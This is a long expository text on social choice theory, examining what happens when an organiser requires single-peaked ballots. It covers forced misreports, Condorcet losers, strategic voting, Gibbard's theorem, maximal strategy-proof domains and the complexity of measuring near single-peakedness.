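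Restricting ballots can even make such manipulation easier to plan. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) examines how hard it is for a coalition to work out which false ballots would elect its candidate when every ballot, including the coalition's own, must be single-peaked. For many voting rules, this problem is NP-hard with unrestricted ballots but solvable in polynomial time with single-peaked ones. This is not true of every rule, and the number of candidates can matter in odd ways. When each voter votes against three candidates and votes carry different weights, the single-peaked problem is easy with four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more. When a referee asked why a single-peaked electorate would not simply use the median, Faliszewski and colleagues replied that real electorates usually can't change their voting rule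 to suit their preferences. An organiser who can impose the ballot requirement may also be able to choose the voting rule, and the case for the requirement is much stronger if the organiser also adopts majority voting.

### Voters outside the theorems

The guarantees of honesty in this section apply only to voters whose true rankings are single-peaked on the organiser's axis. For other voters, they do not establish which ranking to report or whether the resulting choice is good by those voters' true preferences.

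*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026) considers a family of "extreme rules" on a tree, a branching version of the axis. If the set of possible rankings is varied enough, these rules are all strategy-proof only when every ranking in the set is single-peaked, so adding even one ranking of another shape makes at least one of the rules open to manipulation. The rule that picks the lowest reported peak shows how this can happen on an ordinary axis. Suppose a housemate likes 23 degrees best but prefers 17 to 20, and the lowest peak anyone else reports is 20. Reporting 23 honestly gives 20, but reporting 17 gives 17, which this housemate prefers.

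Some theorems cover other shapes. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) describes all the strategy-proof rules for locating a public facility when some people have a favourite location and others have a least favourite one and like the facility better the farther it is from there. But the paper assumes that everyone knows which people have which kind of preference, so that each person can choose among reports of the right shape. The ballot requirement accepts the same rankings from everyone, and an organiser usually doesn't know which kind of preference each voter has.

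Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the median rule presumes the planner knows in advance that preferences are single-peaked. They find this plausible when citizens choose how much of a public good to buy and share the cost equally. If each citizen wants more of both the public good and private consumption, and prefers a balance of the two to an extreme, then preferences over the amount of the public good are single-peaked. They think a planner is less likely to know how preferences are restricted in presidential elections.

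## What is lost when some voters cannot report their true ranking

A voter whose true ranking does not fit the organiser's axis has to report a different ranking, and the group's loss depends on which one. We assume for now that each such voter stays as close to the truth as possible by casting the accepted ballot that reverses the fewest pairs of alternatives in their true ranking, though they may have reasons to do otherwise.

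### The nearest accepted ballot

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, which equals the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) uses this distance to measure how far a ranking is from being single-peaked. On the axis a, b, c, the closest accepted ballot for a voter who holds "a, c, b" is "a, b, c", and for a voter who holds "c, a, b" it is "c, b, a". Each of these ballots is one swap from the voter's true ranking, and the other accepted ballots are farther away.

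With more alternatives, the single-peaked ballot nearest to a voter's true ranking is harder to spot. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast method for finding it. The method fills in the ballot from the bottom, at each step placing one of the two ends of the remaining axis in the lowest open position. This reverses the order between that alternative and every remaining one the voter truly ranks below it. The method counts these reversals for both ends at every step and finds the sequence of choices with the fewest in total.

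Suppose a town is choosing the height of a flood wall, from 0 to 4 metres. One resident would rather have no wall, but thinks that any wall should be as high as possible, because a low one spoils the view without stopping the water. This resident's ranking is "0, 4, 3, 2, 1". Putting 0 last reverses four pairs, and the rest of the ranking is already single-peaked. Putting 4 last reverses only three pairs, but making the rest single-peaked reverses at least three more. So the nearest accepted ballot is "4, 3, 2, 1, 0", which puts the resident's favourite last. The only accepted ballot that keeps 0 at the top is "0, 1, 2, 3, 4", which a real resident might well prefer even though it reverses six pairs.

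### How many rankings the requirement excludes

With m alternatives, the organiser accepts 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings.

| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Accepted rankings | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

Every ranking would have to be equally likely for the last column to give the share of voters who can report honestly. In practice, some rankings are much rarer than others. Hardly anyone, for example, likes a thermostat setting of 16 degrees best and 25 second. If one voter in twenty ranks ten candidates by something other than their place on the axis, the requirement constrains one voter in twenty, even though it allows only about one in 7,000 of the possible rankings.

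Such estimates depend heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculate the probability that a whole electorate is single-peaked on some axis. Under that assumption, this almost never happens, even with few voters and candidates. In the Pólya urn model, each ranking that one voter holds becomes more likely for the next voter. If this effect is strong enough, the probability that n voters are single-peaked is greater than 1/n. It is higher still in the Mallows model, where voters' rankings cluster tightly around a common reference ranking.

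A few voters whose preferences don't fit the pattern are enough to keep an election from being single-peaked. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) attributes the near absence of fully single-peaked real-world elections to "maverick" voters, whose preferences depend on such things as a candidate's religion or gender.

The count also doesn't measure how much the excluded voters have to change their rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues measured this for eight candidates and found that, averaged over all possible rankings, the nearest single-peaked ballot reverses 28.4 per cent of the pairs of candidates, or about 8 of 28. If the organiser submitted the same ballot for everybody, it would reverse 14 pairs on average. With 1,000 candidates, the nearest single-peaked ballot reverses about 48 per cent of the pairs, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent for a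 ballot that ignores the voter's ranking. These averages, too, treat all rankings as equally likely, and a voter whose ranking mostly follows the axis will lose much less.

They also found that the accepted ballot nearest to a voter's true ranking is often the axis read from left to right or from right to left. With four alternatives, this holds for 12 of the 24 possible rankings, although the organiser accepts six other ballots. Forced misreports can therefore make a group look more polarised than it is.

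### Overruling everyone

Suppose every member of a group ranks the alternatives a, c, b, and the organiser has chosen the axis a, b, c. They all submit a, b, c, so that is the group ranking. Alternative a wins, as it should, but the group ranking puts b above c even though every member prefers c to b.

This matters if a drops out. Arrow discussed the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have cast their ballots. If that happens to a, the organiser will take the next name in the group ranking and declare b elected, even though everybody likes b least. If the members voted again on b and c alone, c would win unanimously, and nobody would have to misreport, since any ranking of two alternatives is single-peaked.

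These members' preferences are ordinary. They may even judge the alternatives along a line, as the organiser hopes, but place c between a and b. Open ballots would have produced the group ranking "a, c, b", without a cycle.

This happens even if the members don't agree on everything, as long as more than half of them rank the options "a, c, b" and the rest also prefer c to b, wherever they rank a.

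If all voters share a ranking that the organiser excludes, no set of permitted ballots can produce that ranking as the majority order. The majority order of single-peaked ballots is itself single-peaked, so it must reverse at least one pair on which everyone agrees.

When voters submit the single-peaked ballot nearest their true ranking, the winner is always somebody's true favourite if there are three alternatives, but may be nobody's favourite if there are five. If every resident of the town ranks the flood walls "0, 4, 3, 2, 1" and submits the nearest ballot, the town builds a four-metre wall, although every resident would rather have none. An organiser who asked residents only for their favourite height would have learned that they all want 0.

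### Electing the Condorcet loser

In the next example, the voters disagree about what is best but mostly agree about what is worst. The axis is again a, b, c.

| Number of voters | True ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, c, b | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| 1 | b, a, c | b, a, c |

Under the voters' true preferences, a beats b by four votes to one and c by three to two, so a is the Condorcet winner. Alternative b also loses to c by four to one, so it is the Condorcet loser. On the ballots, however, b beats both a and c by three to two, so the group elects b, which four of its five members truly rank last.

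For example, b could be a centrist candidate whom almost everyone thinks dishonest. Voters on the left and right would rather have each other's candidate, but the organiser accepts only ballots on which both camps rank the centrist second. The result can be more lopsided in a larger group. If the true rankings are "a, c, b" for 50 voters, "c, a, b" for another 50 and "b, a, c" for one, b wins although 100 of the 101 voters rank it last.

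The median rule gives the same result even when no voter reports anything false. The five true peaks are a, a, b, c and c, so their median is b. The mistake comes from the organiser's assumption that anyone who likes a best must prefer b to c.

In this case, the voters' true rankings contained no cycle for the requirement to prevent. None of the five voters ranks a last, so all their true rankings are single-peaked on the axis b, a, c. Honest voters would have elected a with that axis or with no requirement. Voters who expected the result might fill in their ballots differently.

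Each ballot in this example differs from the voter's true ranking in at most one pair. So an organiser can't assume the requirement will do little harm just because every voter's true ranking is nearly single-peaked.

### A false ballot made of true answers

These examples assume that each constrained voter finds the accepted ballot closest to their true ranking. If the organiser uses a questionnaire, the voter may be unable to choose that ballot. Conitzer's left-wing voter with the friend a5 was one swap away from an accepted ballot, but the quick questionnaire reversed 9 of the 28 pairs of candidates. With 20 candidates and the same kind of friend just right of the centre, it would reverse 54 of 190 pairs, although one swap would again be enough to reach an accepted ballot.

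Such an error can change the winner. Suppose there are four other voters, with single-peaked preferences and peaks at a2, a3, a6 and a7. The left-wing voter's true favourite is a1, so the median of the true peaks is a3, which is also the Condorcet winner under the true preferences. The single-peaked ballot nearest this voter's true ranking would keep a1 at the top and elect a3. But the questionnaire records the voter's peak as a5, which moves the median to a5. The friend therefore wins, even though the voter prefers a3 and answered every question truthfully.

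### The power to set the axis

In the three-voter cycle of "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b", each alternative comes last for exactly one voter. Whichever alternative the organiser puts in the middle of the axis, the voter who ranks it last has to misreport.

| Middle of the axis | Voter who must misreport | That voter's ballot | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | voter 2 (b, c, a) | b, a, c | a, b, c |
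| b | voter 3 (c, a, b) | c, b, a | b, c, a |
| c | voter 1 (a, b, c) | a, c, b | c, a, b |

The middle alternative wins every time. The voter who truly ranks it last has to rank it second on the ballot, and this false report elects it by reversing the one majority contest it would have lost.

Suppose an odd number of voters choose among three alternatives by the median rule, and no alternative is the first choice of more than half of them. Then fewer than half of the peaks lie on either side of the middle alternative, so the median peak is in the middle. An organiser who knows roughly how the first choices will fall can therefore elect any of the three by choosing an axis with that alternative in the middle. Only an alternative that more than half of the voters put first is safe from this, since it wins on every axis. With more than three alternatives, an organiser who wants x to win has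 to divide the others into two groups, neither with more than half of the first choices, and place x between them.

A chairperson who sets the order of pairwise votes has a similar power when majorities cycle, because the outcome then depends on that order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Charles Plott made the idea of path independence precise in 1973. A group might divide its options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the winners. Its procedure is path independent if the final choice doesn't depend on how it divided the options. Majority voting is path independent with an odd number of single-peaked ballots, but the outcome can still depend on the earlier choice of axis.

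Choosing the axis also gives more control over the result than choosing the order of votes. If there is a Condorcet winner and people vote honestly, it wins in any order. In the example of the unpopular centrist, a chairperson who controlled only the order of votes could not have stopped a from winning, but an organiser who chooses the axis can elect a, b or c.

How freely the organiser can choose the order depends on the alternatives. Temperatures and budgets have an obvious order, and voters would notice if somebody put 23 degrees between 17 and 18. Candidates for office have no such order, and two honest observers may disagree about which of three is the centrist. Conitzer warns that voters might suspect the organiser of undue influence, and in an election like this they would have good grounds to, even if the organiser had no favourite.

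Conitzer would like software to learn the relevant information from the voters' answers instead. That makes sense for an organiser who only wants to ask fewer questions. If the organiser also restricts ballots, the power to choose the winner passes to whoever sets the order in which voters arrive. Suppose the three voters in the cycle arrive one after another, and the organiser accepts a ballot only if it shares an axis with the earlier ones. Voters 1 and 2 report honestly, which puts c and a at the ends of the axis and b in the middle. Voter 3 then has to misreport, and b, voter 3's last choice, wins. In any other order, the last voter's last choice also wins.

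An organiser could avoid suspicion of favouritism by promising to use the axis that constrains the fewest voters, but not in the cycle, where every axis constrains exactly one voter and the organiser must still choose among them.

### Arrow's theorem and the whole procedure

In the whole procedure, each voter first turns a true ranking into an accepted ballot, and then the organiser counts the majorities. The requirement seems to escape Arrow's theorem only if one ignores the first step and looks just at the ballots, which are always single-peaked.

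The procedure still has to deal with every possible profile of true preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow tied the range of profiles a procedure must handle to what its designer knows about people's preferences before asking them. Requiring single-peaked ballots gives an organiser no such knowledge, because it restricts what voters may report without changing what they prefer.

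So Arrow's theorem applies to the whole procedure. Since the procedure produces a group ranking for every profile of true preferences, it must break at least one of Arrow's other conditions. It has no dictator, because if one voter ranks the options "a, b, c" and all the others rank them "c, b, a", the group ranking is "c, b, a", whoever the lone voter is.

Requiring single-peaked reports breaks the condition that the group must respect unanimous preferences. On the axis a, b, c, when every voter holds "a, c, b", the group ranking puts b above c, although everyone prefers c to b. The requirement also breaks the condition that the group's choice between two alternatives must depend only on how the voters rank those two. If the voters change only their opinion of a, so that everyone holds "c, b, a", they all still prefer c to b, but the group ranking now puts c above b.

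Majority voting with open ballots and honest voters meets both of these conditions for every profile. It fails only by not always producing a ranking, and with an odd number of voters this failure occurs only when there is a cycle. The requirement guarantees a ranking, but it can also impose a loss on groups whose preferences contain no cycle. Arrow thought the only basis for objecting to respecting unanimity was a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want".

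If the true preferences contain a cycle, it remains after the vote. If the three voters adopt b and later vote on a against b alone, they will replace b with a by two votes to one. The requirement can't prevent this, because it excludes no ballots when there are only two alternatives.

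## How voters without a truthful ballot decide what to report

A voter who has to misreport won't necessarily choose the accepted ballot closest to their true preferences. Some voters might do so on principle or because it takes less thought. Others will look for the accepted ballot that gets them the best result, and that choice can depend on what everyone else reports.

### What one voter can achieve

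Suppose the number of voters is odd. For any one voter, let L and R be the middle two of the others' reported peaks, ordered from left to right. If the voter reports L or anything to its left, L wins. If they report R or anything to its right, R wins. If they report a peak between L and R, that peak wins. The voter can therefore get any outcome from L to R, but no other. This holds for both the median rule and majority voting on single-peaked ballots, since both elect the median peak.

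A single-peaked voter gets the best of these outcomes by reporting honestly, as in the thermostat example, but someone who dislikes compromise can get a worse outcome by honestly reporting their favorite. Suppose the group is choosing a number from 0 to 10, and such a voter prefers numbers farther from 5, with a slight preference for 10 over 0. If the others' middle peaks are 3 and 6, the best available outcome for this voter is 3, because it is farther from 5 than 6 is, and they must report 3 or less to get it. If the others' middle peaks are 4 and 8, the best available outcome is 8, and the voter must report 8 or more. No number meets both conditions, so this voter has no ballot that is always best.

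The voter only needs to consider reporting 0 or 10. Reporting 0 always yields L, reporting 10 always yields R, and no outcome between L and R is farther from 5 than both of them. The voter should report 0 if the midpoint of L and R is below 5, and 10 if it is above. A voter who doesn't know where the midpoint lies has to weigh the probabilities. If the two cases above are the only possible ones, 10 is the better report on average unless the first case has a probability above two thirds.

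The accepted ballot closest to this voter's true ranking lists the numbers from 10 down to 0. In the first case, 6 wins if the voter submits that ballot, although the voter could have made 3 win by submitting a different one.

Under the median rule with three or more voters, a voter whose ranking is not single-peaked has no report that is best in every situation. Such a voter, with peak p, prefers some alternative z to some y that lies between p and z. If half of the others report each end of the scale, the voter's own report wins, so only p is best. If half of the others report y and half report z, reporting p elects y, but reporting z elects z, which the voter prefers. This is why the housemate whose favourite is 17 degrees gained by reporting 21.

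### Two camps that rank the same alternative last

In the example of the unpopular centrist, the axis is a, b, c. Two voters rank "a, c, b", two rank "c, a, b" and one ranks "b, a, c". If they all report their true peaks, b wins, although four of the five rank it last.

These reports are not an equilibrium, a set of ballots where no voter can get a better outcome by changing only their own. If one c-supporter reports a instead, three of the five peaks are at a, so a wins, which this voter prefers to b. The true Condorcet winner is also a. If one a-supporter reports c instead, c wins. But if one voter from each camp switches, a and c have two reports each, and b wins again.

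| | No c-supporter concedes | One c-supporter concedes |
|---|---|---|
| No a-supporter concedes | b wins | a wins |
| One a-supporter concedes | c wins | b wins |

The c-supporter who concedes submits "a, b, c", which reverses two pairs in their true ranking. The nearest accepted ballot, "c, b, a", reverses only one pair but helps elect their last choice. Submitting "a, b, c" is therefore better for this voter, and for three of the other four, even though it is farther from the voter's true ranking.

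The b-supporter has single-peaked preferences and can safely report b. Each of the other four voters can change the outcome only when the remaining three split two to one between a and c. If two of those three report a, the fourth voter elects a by reporting a, but elects b by reporting c. So each of the four should report whichever of a and c has more support among the other three, even if it is their second choice.

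These four voters can divide between a and c in 16 ways. The six even splits elect b, and none of them is an equilibrium. The other ten are all equilibria, of which five elect a and five elect c. All five voters reporting b is also an equilibrium, since no voter could change the result alone, but four of them would be reporting their last choice even though naming their favourite could never hurt them.

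To coordinate, the voters need to know that a and c are level and that the other camp also ranks b last, which they could learn from an opinion poll. They also need to know which camp will give way. They can't learn this from a poll of true preferences, because the answer depends on what each camp expects the other to do. Every voter in the two camps wants someone to concede, but would prefer it to be someone from the other camp.

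If the four voters have no way to agree, they may often fail to defeat b. Suppose each values their favourite at 2, their second choice at 1 and b at 0. In one equilibrium, each concedes with a probability of about 22 per cent, and b wins about 49 per cent of the time. Real voters may reason quite differently. The closest evidence on how people handle such choices comes from school-choice experiments.

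In a larger group, a voter acting alone may be unable to improve the result. Suppose 45 voters rank "a, c, b", another 45 rank "c, a, b" and 11 rank "b, a, c". An alternative at the end of the axis needs 51 reports to win, so six c-supporters would have to switch to a together. Because no single voter can change the result, reporting true peaks is an equilibrium, and b wins although 90 of the 101 voters rank it last. A party that could instruct its supporters would coordinate the switch more easily than the voters could by themselves.

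With open ballots and majority voting, the original five voters wouldn't have this problem. Honest ballots would elect a, and no single voter could get a better result by lying. Both c-supporters would have to report "c, b, a" to create a cycle.

The conceding c-supporter gains from a misreport without creating a cycle. This is consistent with the earlier result that, under majority voting, voters gain from lying only if they create a cycle, because that result compares a lie with a profile of honest ballots, and under the requirement the four voters who rank b last can't submit honest ballots. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, stress that the argument needs both the true profile and the reported one to be among those the rule accepts. They also prove that, on the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, majority rule is the only strategy-proof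 rule that has no dictator and lets every alternative win at some profile, if the number of voters is odd and the number of alternatives is finite and at least three. The five voters' true profile is in that set, but the organiser's axis excludes it.

### Why a different ballot would not help

Switching to another kind of ballot, on which voters approve alternatives, award points or answer a series of questions, would not give every voter a safe choice. Gibbard (1973) proved this for every kind of ballot in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. His theorem is about game forms, which specify what each participant may do and which outcome follows from every combination of actions, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. Voting under the ballot requirement is a game form in which the available actions are the accepted ballots.

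Gibbard proved that a game form must have a dictator if it has at least three possible outcomes, involves no chance, and gives every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* defines a dictator as a participant who, for every outcome, has an action that brings it about regardless of what the others do.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that collect rankings, but a short argument extends it to other ballots. Suppose every voter had an always-best ballot for each ranking they might hold. An assistant could ask voters for their true rankings and fill in those ballots for them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the assistant, so the assistant and the count together would form a strategy-proof rule for all rankings, which by the theorem would have a dictator. The median rule has no dictator when there are three or more voters, so some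 voters must lack an always-best ballot. The organiser can change who these voters are by changing the ballot, but can't give everyone an always-best ballot.

Using chance partly solves the problem. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) showed that a game form that uses chance and still gives everyone a dominant strategy must be a random mixture of simpler ones. In each of these, either only one person can influence the outcome or only two fixed alternatives can win. The organiser could draw one voter at random and elect that voter's favourite, which in the five-voter case would elect b one time in five. Or the organiser could draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. Then a would win two times in three, c one time in three, and b never.

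If a group chooses among three alternatives by voting on a random pair, an alternative that everyone ranks first still loses a third of the time. *Maximal Domain for Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules in Economies with One Public Good* (Morimoto 2011) cites Gibbard's 1977 result that only random dictatorships always choose a unanimous favorite and never reward a voter for misreporting, whatever the voters' preferences.

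### How far preferences can depart from single-peakedness

Gibbard's theorem allows for every possible preference, but an organiser may expect only a few that aren't single-peaked. The plain median can't accommodate any of these, since every ranking that isn't single-peaked gives its holder a reason to lie in some situation. Median-type rules with fixed ballots in the interior of the scale can accommodate some.

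Suppose three voters choose a number from 0 to 10, and the organiser adds fixed ballots at 3 and 7 and takes the median of all five. A voter who likes 5 best and says so keeps the result between 3 and 7. To never have a reason to lie, this voter must have single-peaked preferences within that range, and must like 3 better than anything lower and 7 better than anything higher. But they can rank the numbers below 3, and those above 7, in any order and still have no reason to lie.

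Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, find the largest set of preferences for which each rule of this kind is strategy-proof, including rules that give voters unequal power. A voter's preferences must be single-peaked over the outcomes that remain possible once the voter has reported honestly, but one of their examples shows that this isn't enough. Two voters choose among positions 1 to 4, and the outcome is the median of their reports and a fixed ballot at 3. One voter ranks the positions 4, 1, 2, 3, from best to worst. If this voter honestly reports 4, only 3 and 4 remain possible, and the voter's preferences over those two are single-peaked. But if the other voter reports 1, an honest report produces 3, the first voter's worst position, while reporting 1 produces 1, the second-best. Barberà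 and colleagues therefore also require the voter to prefer the remaining outcomes to any reachable ones that lie farther from the voter's favourite in the same direction.

These results leave open whether a different kind of rule could allow a wider range of preferences. Berga and Serizawa (2000), in *Maximal domain for strategy-proof rules with one public good*, therefore don't assume a median-type rule. They look for the largest set of preferences for which any strategy-proof rule exists, provided that no voter has a veto, so that whatever one voter prefers, the others can still bring about any outcome. The set must also include enough single-peaked preferences, with at least one for every possible peak. They find that this is the set of convex preferences. A preference is convex if, for any outcome, the outcomes the voter likes at least as much form one unbroken stretch of the scale.

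Convexity allows ties that single-peakedness forbids. A housemate may be equally happy with anything from 18 to 20 degrees, or find everything above 25 equally unbearable. But among rankings without ties, only single-peaked ones are convex. So an organiser who wants a strategy-proof rule without vetoes cannot add any of the rankings that the ballot requirement excludes. Morimoto proves a similar result for rules that use chance. If the organiser accepts vetoes, some non-convex preferences can be allowed, and Berga and Serizawa give an example with no dictator.

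Ching and Serizawa (1998), in *A maximal domain for the existence of strategy-proof rules*, find a similar limit when people divide a fixed amount of something and each has an ideal share. If three people with ideal shares of 2, 5 and 7 hours have to divide 10 hours of work, the uniform rule caps everyone at 4 hours, so they work 2, 4 and 4. When preferences over shares are single-peaked, this is the only rule that is strategy-proof and efficient and treats people alike. Ching and Serizawa show that the largest set of preferences for which such a rule exists differs from the single-peaked ones only by allowing several equally good shares at the top. They conclude that single-peakedness can't be relaxed in any essential way. Their result doesn't apply directly to voting, where everyone gets the same outcome.

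An organiser could also start from a rule and ask what preferences it requires. Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness*, consider strategy-proof rules that use only first choices, treat voters alike and follow unanimous first choices. If such a rule works for an even number of voters with sufficiently varied preferences, those preferences must satisfy a generalised form of single-peakedness. Chatterji and Massó derive an order from the rule itself by looking at which of two alternatives wins when the voters are split between them, so the alternatives needn't lie on a line beforehand.

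### Which median-type rules are hardest to manipulate

If some voters will have a reason to lie under any acceptable rule, the organiser can still try to limit how many do. In *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, Arribillaga and Massó (2014) call one rule at least as manipulable as a second if every preference with which a voter could benefit from lying under the second rule is also one with which a voter could benefit from lying under the first.

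Each rule for n voters chooses the median of the reported peaks and n + 1 fixed ballots, labeled x₁ to xₙ₊₁ from left to right. Only four of the fixed ballots affect how two rules compare in manipulability. x₁ and xₙ₊₁ are the limits of what the group can choose, and x₂ and xₙ are the limits of what remains possible after a voter has reported a peak between them. Leaving aside rules that always choose the same outcome, one rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when its interval from x₁ to xₙ₊₁ contains the other rule's, and its interval from x₂ to xₙ does too.

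By this standard, the plain median is among the most manipulable of these rules, because with three or more voters both of its intervals cover the whole scale. These wide intervals make the median responsive to voters, but they also give more voters a reason to lie.

A rule that favours the status quo is less manipulable than the plain median. Suppose five voters choose a number from 0 to 10 and the status quo is 5. The rule adds six fixed ballots, four at 5, one at 0 and one at 10, and takes the median of all eleven. The result is 5 unless all five voters' peaks lie on the same side of 5, in which case it is the peak nearest 5. No rule that follows unanimous first choices is less manipulable. For example, a voter might like 7 best, prefer higher numbers to lower ones up to 7, and prefer 10 to 8. Under the plain median, this voter should falsely report 10 if the others' middle peaks are 8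 and 10, because the result is then 10 instead of 8. Under the status-quo rule, reporting 7 keeps the result from exceeding 7, so it doesn't matter how the voter ranks higher numbers.

With this protection, the group can end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. If two voters want 0 and three want 10, the status-quo rule chooses 5, even if all five prefer both 0 and 10 to 5. Arribillaga and Massó show that, once all preferences are possible, this problem can arise with any fixed ballot strictly between the ends of the scale.

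Their measure depends on whether a voter could ever gain by lying, however rare or hard to spot the opportunity. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* considers whether voters would notice. A manipulation is obvious if the best possible result of lying is better than the best possible result of honesty, or if the worst possible result of lying is better than the worst possible result of honesty. A rule has no obvious manipulations exactly when any voter who can veto an alternative with some ballot also vetoes it with every honest ballot that doesn't rank it first.

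The plain median passes this test with three or more voters, since no voter can veto any outcome. The rule that elects the lowest reported peak fails it, although it is less manipulable than the median in Arribillaga and Massó's comparison. Under that rule, the voter who dislikes 5 and likes 10 best risks getting 5 by reporting honestly, but can guarantee 0 by reporting 0. Under the median, the same voter has to guess where the others' middle peaks lie. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares rules by how much information voters need to manipulate them safely.

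### When the organiser knows who has a worst point

Some voters have a worst point, or dip, instead of a peak. People who dislike dogs, for example, may want a new dog park as far from home as possible, while dog owners have a peak. If the organiser knows who belongs to which group, a rule can make honesty safe for everyone without letting one voter dictate the result. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* shows that every strategy-proof rule then works in two steps. First, the people with peaks report them, and the rule picks either a winner or a shortlist of two neighbouring locations. The people with dips then report their dips, and if there is a shortlist, the rule uses all the reports to choose between the two locations.

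In one of the paper's examples, the facility can go anywhere from kilometre 1 to kilometre 2 of a road, or at kilometre 3 or 4. Suppose it is a dog park, with three dog owners and three residents who dislike dogs. If the owners' peaks are 1, 1.5 and 4, the rule picks 1.5 whatever the other residents report. If the owners' peaks are 1, 3 and 4, the shortlist is 2 and 3. Only the owner with peak 1 prefers kilometre 2, so it needs the support of two of the other residents to win. If their dips are 1, 3 and 3, the two with a dip at 3 prefer kilometre 2, and it wins.

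People with dips can safely report honestly because they influence only a choice between two locations, but this limit takes away most of their influence. If the facility could go anywhere on an unbroken stretch of road, no two possible locations would be neighbours, so there would never be a shortlist of two and people with dips would have no influence.

In the five-voter case, with the axis a, b, c, the four voters who rank b last all have their dip at b, and the fifth has a peak there. If the organiser knows who has a dip and wants a strategy-proof rule under which each of the three alternatives can win, the paper's theorem implies that b must win whenever the fifth voter names it, whatever the other four report. The organiser can avoid this by removing b from the options. A majority vote between a and c is strategy-proof, and a wins by three votes to two.

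An organiser who doesn't know which voters have a dip might instead accept both kinds of ranking from everyone. More voters could then submit their true rankings, but some might get a better outcome by misreporting. According to the same paper, Berga and Serizawa in 2000 and Achuthankutty and Roy in 2018 showed that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility applies again if any voter may have either kind of preference. With three or more possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships.

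## How often preferences are not single-peaked and how often majorities cycle

Requiring single-peaked ballots does more harm when more voters have to misreport their preferences, and more good when majorities would otherwise cycle more often. Researchers can roughly estimate both frequencies from ranked ballots, opinion surveys and parliamentary votes. Departures from single-peaked preferences are harder to measure than cycles, because one voter with an odd ranking can stop a set of thousands of rankings from being single-peaked. Researchers therefore measure how much of the set they would have to change to make it single-peaked.

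### How close a profile comes

The simplest measure is the smallest number of voters whose removal leaves a single-peaked profile. This is also the number who would have to misreport if the organiser chose the best possible axis. A worse axis can force many more to misreport. In the group of 101 voters with the unpopular centrist, the axis a, b, c forces 100 voters to misreport, while an axis with a in the middle forces none.

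Removing alternatives instead of voters makes sense when one option keeps preferences from being single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues imagine a vote on tax rates in which people reject 20 per cent on principle because it is the unpopular status quo. Without that option, their rankings of the other rates might all be single-peaked, but the group could no longer choose 20 per cent.

Counting the voters whose rankings are not single-peaked treats small and large departures alike. Conitzer's left-wing voter, who ranks one friend a place too high, counts the same as somebody who ranks the candidates in no discernible order. Counting the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to make each ballot single-peaked distinguishes the two. A researcher can add up the swaps over all ballots, or find the axis that minimizes the largest number of swaps needed on any one ballot. Another measure lets each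 voter disregard a few alternatives, not necessarily the same ones, which would suit an electorate in which everybody has a friend among the candidates.

The table, based on the survey by Elkind and colleagues, shows which of these measures a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed answers are easy to check.

| What has to change | Best axis still to be found | Axis already fixed |
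|---|---|---|
| Voters removed | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Alternatives removed | polynomial | polynomial |
| Swaps, added up over all ballots | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Swaps in the most heavily changed ballot | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Alternatives disregarded, voter by voter | NP-complete | polynomial |

If the axis is fixed, the organiser can find the number of voters to remove by checking each ballot and counting those that don't fit. Choosing the axis is the hard part, as *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* proves with a construction built from Condorcet's cycle. The construction starts with any group of people, some pairs of whom are friends. Each person becomes a voter, and each friendship becomes three alternatives a, b and c. One of the two friends ranks these three "c, a, b", the other ranks them "b, c, a", and everybody else ranks them "a,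 b, c". No axis fits all three rankings, so the organiser must remove either one of the two friends or all of the others. In a large group, removing the fewest voters therefore means choosing the fewest people such that every friendship includes at least one of them. This is the vertex cover problem, long known to be NP-hard.

### Finding the axis that constrains the fewest voters

With three alternatives, a ranking is single-peaked unless it puts the middle alternative last, so the best axis has the alternative with the fewest last places in the middle. At least one alternative is ranked last by no more than a third of the voters, so the best axis never prevents more than a third from reporting their true ranking. The three-voter cycle reaches that limit because each alternative is ranked last by one voter.

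With a few more alternatives, a computer can try every axis. An axis and its mirror image accept the same rankings, so m alternatives give m!/2 axes to try, which is 20,160 for eight alternatives and about 1.8 million for ten. Twenty alternatives give more than 10^18, which is too many. Elkind and colleagues mention a polynomial-time method that never removes more than twice as many voters as necessary. If it removes 10 per cent of voters, the true minimum is between 5 and 10 per cent.

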